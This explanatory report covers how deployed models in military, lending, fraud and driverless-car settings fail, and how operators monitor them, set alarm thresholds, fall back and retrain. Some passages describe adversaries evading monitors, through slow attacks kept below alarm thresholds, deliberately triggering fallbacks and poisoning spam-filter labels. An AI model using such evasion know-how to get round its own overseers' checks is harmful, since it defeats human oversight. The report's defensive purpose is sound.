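Armed forces keep most test results secret, and many published figures come from people with a stake in the systems being tested. Project Maven, which the US Defense Department began in 2017, uses AI to find objects such as tanks in drone and satellite images. In tests reported in 2024, it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In snow, its accuracy reportedly fell to around 30%.

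Snow is unfamiliar to a model trained mostly on other landscapes, but it also hides vehicles from people. Without the analysts' accuracy on the same snowy images, it is unclear how much of the drop in accuracy was due to the model. A dummy tank, unlike snow, is built to cause errors, and the 60% and 30% figures do not measure how Maven handles such deception.

The OECD's *US Military's Project Maven AI Causes Harm and Faces Limitations* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, covers a *New York Times* report on Maven's limits in Ukraine. The *Kyiv Independent* described Maven's results there as mixed and noted that further details were not public.

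Maven remained in use in 2026. According to Lawfare, its software reportedly supported American operations against Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president, but this doesn't show how often the software is right. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that people can check the labels the AI assigns, and that one American command combined 179 data sources in 2024. Both features could limit the damage from a mistaken label, but CSIS's description draws on unpublished documents from Palantir, which makes the software.

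In Ukraine, countermeasures sometimes worked within weeks. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur artillery shells, which steer by satellite signals, at first hit their targets about 70% of the time. Six weeks later the rate had fallen to 6% because Russian forces had learned to jam the signals. Excalibur does not use a learned model, so its decline shows only how fast an opponent can adapt.

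Jamming can also cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so some drones are built to recognise the terrain or their target without outside signals. The Kyiv Independent cites an unnamed source who said AI kept some Ukrainian drones accurate to within metres despite jamming. The analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated in 2025 that self-steering drones hit 70% to 80% of targets, compared with 10% to 20% for manually controlled ones. Her figures are not from a controlled test.

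Jamming blocks a drone's signal but does not deceive its recognition model. Smoke, camouflage and decoys interfere with recognition, but independent figures on how well they work against these drones are hard to find. A high hit rate under jamming is therefore weak evidence of how the drones will perform against the next round of countermeasures.

### Forecasting attacks and new wars

The US Army's Raven Sentry, which analysts in Afghanistan began developing in 2019, predicted insurgent attacks from past attacks and from data such as weather and local events. Thomas Spahr, an Army colonel who had worked in intelligence there, reported in 2024 that it had reached about 70% accuracy by October 2020, meaning that an attack followed about seven in ten of its warnings. He considered it about as accurate as human analysts, but much faster.

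The 70% figure does not show how many attacks came without a warning, and it comes from someone involved in the work. Raven Sentry closed in August 2021, when American forces left, so the Taliban had little time to learn how it worked. Spahr expected future opponents to trick such systems and corrupt their data.

Forecasts of war between or within countries can look accurate while missing every new war. Suppose 30 of 200 countries are at war, and in a given month one country's war ends and a war begins in a peaceful country. A forecast of no change is right about 198 countries, or 99%. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call forecasting outbreaks in previously peaceful countries the "hard problem" of conflict prediction.

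A model built to predict outbreaks of war will raise mostly false alarms, as detectors of rare events tend to. Few wars begin in any year, so researchers also need a long time to find out which model is better.

A country with no recent war provides little data for training a model to predict an outbreak there, even if nobody hides anything. Governments often also hide their plans. Before invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia described its troop movements as exercises and denied that it would attack. These statements could have led a model that used official statements to underestimate the risk. They would not have affected a model based on counts of past battles, but that model would have had no data on the decision to invade.

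### Warnings that prevent what they predict

If soldiers act on a correct warning and stop the attack, the record shows what looks like a false alarm. Let q be the share of warnings that an attack would have followed if nobody had acted, and e the share of those attacks that the response prevents. The share of warnings that an attack actually follows is

$$q\,(1 - e)$$

With q at 70%, a response that prevents half of the attacks makes the warnings look 35% accurate, and one that prevents 90% makes them look 7% accurate. Raven Sentry's warnings may therefore have been more than 70% accurate if commanders acted on some of them. Sometimes the attackers move to another town, and the record then contains an apparent false alarm in the first town and an apparent surprise attack in the second, although the warning was right.

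In the spring of 1973, Israel put forces on alert because of signs that Egypt might attack, and no attack came. Israeli commanders could not tell from the outcome whether the alert had deterred Egypt or there had been no immediate threat. Egypt also held repeated exercises near the border, which made later preparations look routine. When Egypt and Syria attacked that October, they caught Israel largely unprepared.

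A model that retrains on such records can make the same mistake. Suppose it warns whenever it estimates the risk of attack at 50% or more, and attacks follow a certain pattern of activity 70% of the time when soldiers don't respond. Soldiers respond to the warnings and prevent half of these attacks, so in the new data attacks follow the pattern only 35% of the time. The retrained model stops warning, soldiers stop responding, and the rate returns to 70%.

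This is easier to correct when the outcome can still be observed after the response. A malicious file is still malicious after a detector blocks it, so an analyst can run it in isolation and check. A bank that declines a payment may never learn whether it was fraudulent, but it can let a small random sample of flagged payments through and measure q directly. An army can hardly ignore a random sample of its warnings when lives are at stake. It has to rely on indirect evidence, such as weapons found at the predicted place or prisoners' accounts of a cancelled attack, and much of it stays secret.

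## Monitoring and fallback in strategic deployments

Most commercial users of models can experiment more freely than an army can. They can decide in advance what to record, when to stop trusting a model and what to do instead.

### Signals to monitor

The most reliable way to monitor a model is to compare its current error on actual outcomes with its error when it was new. An average over all cases can hide a serious problem in a small group. If 5% of borrowers come through one broker and their default rate jumps from 10% to 30%, the overall rate rises by only one percentage point. A lender should therefore track errors separately by score range, region and sales channel, and set higher alarm thresholds because checking more groups produces more false alarms.

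Outcomes often come late or not at all. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), list this among the obstacles to monitoring, along with a lack of baselines and thresholds. In the meantime, a lender can monitor its inputs. Banks commonly use the population stability index:

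$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Here e_i is the share of applicants in band i of a feature, such as income, in the training data, and a_i is the share now. If the shares in three bands move from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%, the index is 0.06. Bankers often treat values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a major shift. These limits are conventions that ignore sample size, and the index cannot detect concept shift.

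The direction of a shift is better evidence of its cause than the size. In the Kenyan experiment, people mostly changed behaviours that the rule rewarded and that were easy to change. Gaming is a likely cause when the features that move most have large weights, are easy to change, and move towards approval. There is no reason to expect a recession to produce that pattern. This check requires estimates of how hard each feature is to change, and the evidence for it comes mainly from that one experiment.

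Gaming can also show up as bunching, where too few people score just below a cutoff and too many just above it. Suppose a smooth distribution would put 1,000 applicants in a narrow band on each side of the cutoff, but 800 fall below it and 1,200 above. The difference of 400 is about nine standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

In 2010, Benjamin Keys and colleagues found that the number of low-documentation subprime mortgages that American lenders sold to investors roughly doubled at a credit score of 620, a common cutoff for such sales. Loans just above 620 defaulted 10% to 25% more often than loans just below, although a higher score should mean a safer borrower. They concluded that lenders checked borrowers less carefully when they could easily sell the loan. Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman later argued that the jump came from lenders' own screening rules. A jump at a cutoff is therefore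 good evidence that someone responded to it, but doesn't show who or why. The absence of a jump is only weak evidence that nobody is gaming the cutoff, because a fraud ring can aim well above it.

A lender can detect a possible failure much sooner by tracking how often its model disagrees with a simple rival model than by waiting for defaults. The rival might use only three facts that are hard to fake, such as income that an employer has confirmed. Suppose the two models normally disagree on 80 of 1,000 applications a month. A rise to 120 would be more than four standard deviations above normal, and the lender would see it that month. Once the outcomes are known, the lender also learns which model was right. The method fails when both models make the same mistake, as KataGo and the Go program with a different type of network did with rings of stones.

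Approving a small random sample of the cases a model would reject reveals outcomes that would otherwise go unobserved. If a lender gives small loans to a random 2% of the applicants it would otherwise reject, each of these borrowers represents 50 such applicants, and the lender can estimate how many good customers it turns away. A bank can estimate the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, to within five percentage points, by letting through a random sample of about 400 at most. If 70% of those are fraudulent and average $100, the measurement costs $28,000.

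The statistical case for random samples is very strong because it doesn't depend on why the data changed. But small samples often miss rare attacks. If one application in 1,000 is fraudulent, a random sample of 400 contains no fraud about two-thirds of the time. Opponents can also exploit the sample by applying repeatedly. If a lender approves 2% of applications at random, someone who applies 50 times under different names has a 64% chance of getting at least one random approval, so the lender has to keep these loans small.

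### Distinguishing outside change from adaptation and attack

Several signals together can separate causes that a single default rate cannot. The table gives the pattern that each cause would usually produce.

| Signal | Outside change, such as a recession | Applicants gaming the form | Fraud ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on outcomes | Spread over many groups, and at other lenders too | Largest for applicants who reached approval by changing their features | Many missed first payments in a few groups |
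| Inputs | Shift whether or not the model uses them | Cheap features with large weights move towards approval | Many similar applications, or shared devices and addresses |
| Scores near the cutoff | Smooth | Bunching just above | Bunching only if the ring knows the cutoff and saves effort |
| Simple rival model | Also gets worse | Stays accurate if its inputs are hard to fake | May fail too if it trusts the stolen identity |
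| Random checks of documents | Documents are true, but borrowers are riskier | Documents overstate the borrower's position | Identities or employers are false |

Random document checks are the most direct test because they measure whether the inputs are true. The Chilean inspection trial also supports making checks unpredictable. The other rows describe tendencies. A recession pushes some desperate applicants to exaggerate their incomes, so two patterns can appear at once. A ring that knows which signals a lender monitors can vary its devices, spread its scores and make the first few payments. But each precaution costs the ring money and delays its profit.

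### Setting the alarm by its cost

The right alarm threshold depends on what false alarms and delays cost. For a CUSUM monitor, the average cost per period is roughly

$$C(h) = \frac{A}{T_0(h)} + \lambda\,c\,D(h)$$

where A is the cost of a false alarm, T₀ the average time between false alarms, λ the chance of a break in each period, c the cost of each undetected period after a break and D the average delay. Suppose a break of one standard deviation comes once in 500 periods and a false alarm costs 10. With the run lengths given earlier, the costs over 500 periods are as follows.

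| | h = 4 | h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Periods before detection | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| Total cost if an undetected period costs 5 | 72 | 63 |
| Total cost if an undetected period costs 20 | 198 | 219 |

The higher threshold is better when an undetected period costs 5, and the lower one is better when it costs 20. The two cost the same when an undetected period costs about 9.5. Siegmund's approximation also gives a formula for the best threshold:

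$$h \approx \ln\!\left(\frac{A}{2\lambda c}\right) - 1.17$$

This gives 5.0 in the first case and 3.7 in the second. Nobody knows λ exactly, but the best h depends on its logarithm, so moderate errors in λ have little effect. If breaks are twice as common as the lender assumed, the best h is 0.7 lower.

The calculation is sound for breaks that occur by chance, but an adversary chooses when to attack and how much to steal each month. A lender that expects adversaries should use a higher value of c and test its threshold against slow attacks designed to stay below it.

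A monitor can use two thresholds, a low one that starts a small investigation and a high one that switches the model off. If the investigation starts at h = 4 and the model is switched off at h = 8, the investigators have about eight periods in between to find the cause. According to Rao and colleagues, a participant in a NIST workshop complained that it is often unclear what the plan is after an anomaly. The plan should name the person who decides, the fallback, and the evidence that would justify switching the model back on.

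### Wider intervals and abstention

The mildest fallback keeps the model but treats its forecasts as less certain. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method for this in 2021, adaptive conformal inference. The forecaster gives a range that should miss the true value a fraction α of the time, and adjusts the next range after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

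Here miss_t is 1 if the last range missed and 0 otherwise, and α_t is the miss rate the forecaster aims for when setting the current range. With α = 10% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α_t by 0.9 percentage points, which widens the next range, and each hit raises it by 0.1 points. If α_t starts at 10%, twelve misses in a row bring it below zero, and the range then includes every possible value.

Gibbs and Candès proved that the average miss rate over T forecasts approaches the intended rate, α, for any sequence of data, even one that an opponent chooses. With these settings, the average differs from α by at most 91/T, which is less than one percentage point after 10,000 forecasts. In their tests on stock volatility and county results from the 2020 American election, the miss rate stayed close to α.

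But the guarantee covers only the long-run average miss rate. If 2% of applicants are fraudsters, the ranges can miss for every one of them while the overall miss rate stays at 10%. Widening ranges after recent misses barely helped the worst model in the Californian traffic study. The method also needs outcomes soon after each forecast. And a range that includes every possible outcome doesn't help a lender decide whether to lend.

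A model that abstains passes doubtful cases to someone else, such as a human reviewer. Suppose a default costs a lender 50, turning away a good borrower costs 20, and a human review costs 5 and is always right. For an applicant with default probability p, approval costs 50p on average and rejection costs 20(1 − p). Both exceed 5 when p is between 10% and 75%, so review is the cheapest option in that range.

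This rule is the best possible if the probabilities are right, but after an attack the model often gives wrong answers a high probability. A fraudster who has learned to get a score of 2% is never sent to a reviewer. KataGo and some of the Android malware detectors also made confident mistakes. Abstention therefore helps mainly with unusual honest cases. A lender facing opponents should also send a random sample of its confident decisions for review.

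### Simple rules and backup models

A lender can also replace its model with a simpler rule, such as lending at most two months' pay, and only to people whose employers confirm their income. This practice is well supported in forecasting, where robust devices recover quickly after a location shift, but less so against opponents, because a fraud ring can work out a simple rule from a few applications. Such a rule should use facts that are hard to fake, even if other facts predict better.

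A second learned model may give less protection than it seems to. If each of two models misses a fraction p of attacks and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both miss the same attack with probability

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If a model and its backup each fail on 5% of cases, both fail on 0.25% of cases when their errors are independent and on 3.1% when the errors have a correlation of 0.6. Models trained on the same data share the gaps in that data, so their errors tend to coincide. Errors can also coincide when people work separately. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written independently to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A backup should therefore use different data or a different kind of evidence, and the operator should measure how often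 the two fail together.

Engineers can prove that some backups are safe. In the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the machine only as long as a simple one could still bring it to safety. A monitor checks this many times a second and switches to the simple controller just before recovery would become impossible. For a car travelling at speed v that can brake at a rate of a, the stopping distance is

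$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 30 metres per second with braking of 6 metres per second squared, the braking distance d is 75 metres. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, a car at a steady speed travels three metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch to braking when the clear road ahead falls to 78 metres. The car then stops in time however badly the learned controller behaves. American F-16 fighters carry a system based on a similar principle, which takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and has saved more than ten pilots.

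This is the best-supported fallback for machines with well-understood physics, but the proof assumes the monitor has correct information. If a camera does not recognise a barrier, the monitor never switches to the fallback, and an opponent can cause the same failure with a decoy or a false signal. In lending, no equation limits what a fraud ring will try next, so there is no equivalent of a stopping distance.

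### Smaller exposure

A lender can still limit its losses. If it lends at most $200,000 a month to new customers and takes ten months to detect a fraud, new customers can steal at most $2 million. Cutting the monthly limit to $50,000 reduces the maximum to $500,000. This maximum holds for any method of attack, including one that nobody has thought of, so a lending limit is the safest protection against unfamiliar opponents. But it also reduces the lender's business and slows its learning about new customers.

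A limit on each account is much weaker than a limit on the total. The Kenyan fraudster with 30 SIM cards could still take 30 small loans. Low exposure before a crisis also protects better than a rule that cuts exposure during one. In August 2007, a quantitative fund with half the borrowing would have lost half as much on the same price moves and had less to sell into a falling market.

### Human decisions and stopping

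People can notice things a model has no input for, such as an applicant who cannot describe the job listed on their form. But they lose skills they do not practise. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

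When humans are the fallback, they also tend to take over at the hardest moment. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little practice flying by hand at high altitude. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

A lender can keep its staff in practice by giving them a random 5% of ordinary applications with the model's score hidden. This would also let the lender regularly compare the staff with the model. The approach is sensible, but there is little direct evidence for it, and staff can share the model's blind spots, as the forecasters who underestimated AI did. Volume is another limit, and Rao and colleagues cite a warning that people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of an AI system they monitor. When 1,000 applications arrive, a team that reviews 50 a day will either build up a backlog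 or stop reading carefully.

When a decision can wait, stopping altogether is the surest way to prevent further errors. In 2012, faulty trading software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and cost the firm about $460 million in 45 minutes. An automatic halt after the first few million dollars of losses would have saved most of that. The software was not a learned model, but the same safeguard applies. In other settings, stopping is dangerous, since a car that halts in a freeway lane can cause a crash. Managers also have a reason to hesitate when a stop is expensive.

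### Waymo's freeway pauses

The driverless taxi company Waymo used a partial fallback twice in 2026. In late April, its Field Safety Committee reviewed six incidents in which cars had driven past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones. The committee met again in May, after the company had identified seven more incidents, and then restricted freeway driving, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (2026). Detection delay therefore includes the time an organisation takes to act on what it knows, and the CUSUM tables omit that time.

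The recall notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) covered 3,871 Waymo driving systems. Waymo's report, which NHTSA (2026) published, attributes some of the failures to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. A backup controller that brakes for construction zones would not have helped where the software did not recognise the zone, because the controller would have needed to recognise it too.

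Waymo updated the software, and by the end of July its cars were about to return to freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). On November 5, three of its cars drove into an active closure on Highway 101. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

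Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The pause affected five areas, three of them outside California and beyond the DMV's authority. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that rides on city streets continued and that Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

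This design removed the riskiest conditions without ending the whole service, and the supervised tests kept producing data on those conditions. A lender could do the same by suspending one product while staff decide a sample of its applications by hand. But the restriction is based on road type, so the fault can still occur in construction zones on city streets, although lower speeds make mistakes there less dangerous.

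The case also shows why it is useful to monitor more than final outcomes. Waymo said the incident on Highway 101 caused no collisions or injuries, so a monitor that counted only crashes would have missed it. The company also says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but an average over all its driving can be that good even if the cars handle a rare situation badly.

When Waymo first returned to the freeways, it evidently had not yet fixed the problem reliably. The DMV now requires proof that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has set no date for a decision. Nobody was trying to deceive the cars, so Waymo's experience is evidence about unfamiliar conditions, not about opponents.

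### Opponents who trigger the fallback

Some opponents trigger the fallback on purpose. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco put traffic cones on the hoods of driverless cars, and the cars stopped. Stopping is a reasonable response to an object the system can't identify, but it meant that one cheap cone could take a car out of service.

A fraud ring might do something similar for profit. Suppose it makes $50,000 a month against a lender's model but could make $200,000 a month against the simple rule the lender uses as a fallback. A burst of obvious fraud triggers the switch and costs the ring $100,000 in wasted identities. If the fallback lasts three months, the ring makes an extra $450,000, or $350,000 after subtracting that cost.

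The lender can remove this incentive by limiting its exposure. If the fallback caps total lending to new customers at $60,000 a month, the ring can gain at most an extra $30,000 over three months, which is less than the trigger costs. In general, a fallback should be tested as if it were permanent and opponents knew about it. An opponent who only wants to stop the service is harder to deter, but the lender can limit the disruption by confining the fallback to the affected region or sales channel. These defences rest more on reasoning about incentives than on field evidence.

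### When automatic retraining is the wrong response

Automatic retraining works well when the change has an outside cause, lasts, and quickly yields reliable outcomes to train on. Malware detectors recovered much of their lost accuracy when experts labelled new files. In several other situations, retraining without human review can make matters worse.

The first danger is false data. Elie Bursztein of Google reported in 2018 that spammers had recently made at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting spam as legitimate mail. Suppose users have reported 100 messages containing a certain phrase, all as spam. If spammers then report 400 more as legitimate, a filter that retrains on the raw reports will estimate that only 20% of such messages are spam. A model that supplies its own labels can also train on false data without any attack on that data, as the malware detectors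 did when they learned from their own mistakes.

Retraining is also wrong when people have acted on the model's warnings and prevented the outcomes it predicted, unless a random sample shows what would have happened if no one had acted.

If gaming makes the weights swing back and forth with each retraining, the lender should move them only part of the way to the newly fitted values each time, or use a strategy-robust rule. After a short-lived shock, such as one month of lockdown, a retrained model may learn a pattern that has already ended.

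A safer procedure is to retrain automatically but release the new model only after checks. The lender can run it alongside the old one without letting it make decisions, test it on known attacks and on cases whose outcomes experts have confirmed, and keep the old version ready. It can also limit how much any one account or broker contributes to the training data. These checks catch familiar problems but do not establish that the new model is safe, as KataGo's defeats after retraining showed.

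### Rules on monitoring

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which replaced SR 11-7, from 2011, as the main American guidance on banks' models. It advises banks to compare predictions with outcomes, check whether models still work as customers and markets change, and have procedures for responding to problems. Responses include adjusting a model's output with an overlay, recalibrating the model or rebuilding it. The guidance also advises banks to consider the combined risk from models that share data, assumptions or methods, a problem that also affects backup models.

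The guidance lets each bank set its own performance thresholds and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

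SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which act on their own. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepted that the old framework did not fit these systems but criticised regulators for removing it without a replacement. In November, the OCC (2026) published a framework that covers part of this gap. It uses the term "Super Intelligence", which American agencies have recently adopted for AI in general.

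The OCC's framework bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure rather than on how advanced the technology is, so a simple program that can make payments may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents. One of its six themes is resilience, which covers detecting, containing and recovering from failures while essential services continue. The framework is a resource for examiners and creates no new expectations for banks, according to Newsroom America.

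NIST's work is also advisory. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops to list problems in monitoring, but they do not prescribe solutions. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI and supports continuous monitoring and updating as the way to keep AI systems secure. The proof gives a bank a reason to keep monitoring, but the bank still has to choose its signals and thresholds.

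In November, NIST published findings from a meeting of more than 400 people on handling AI incidents. It plans to update its guidelines for responding to cyberattacks and do further work on monitoring and collecting evidence (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, focused on AI agents. The public can comment on the draft until December 18, 2026.

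The European Union's AI Act makes monitoring a legal duty for high-risk systems. Providers will have to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan, and report serious incidents to the authorities. Organisations that use such a system will have to monitor it and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

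The EU AI Act lists judging whether a person is creditworthy as a high-risk use, but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The Act will therefore require a European lender to monitor its credit model but not its fraud model, even though the fraud model faces the lender's most determined opponents.
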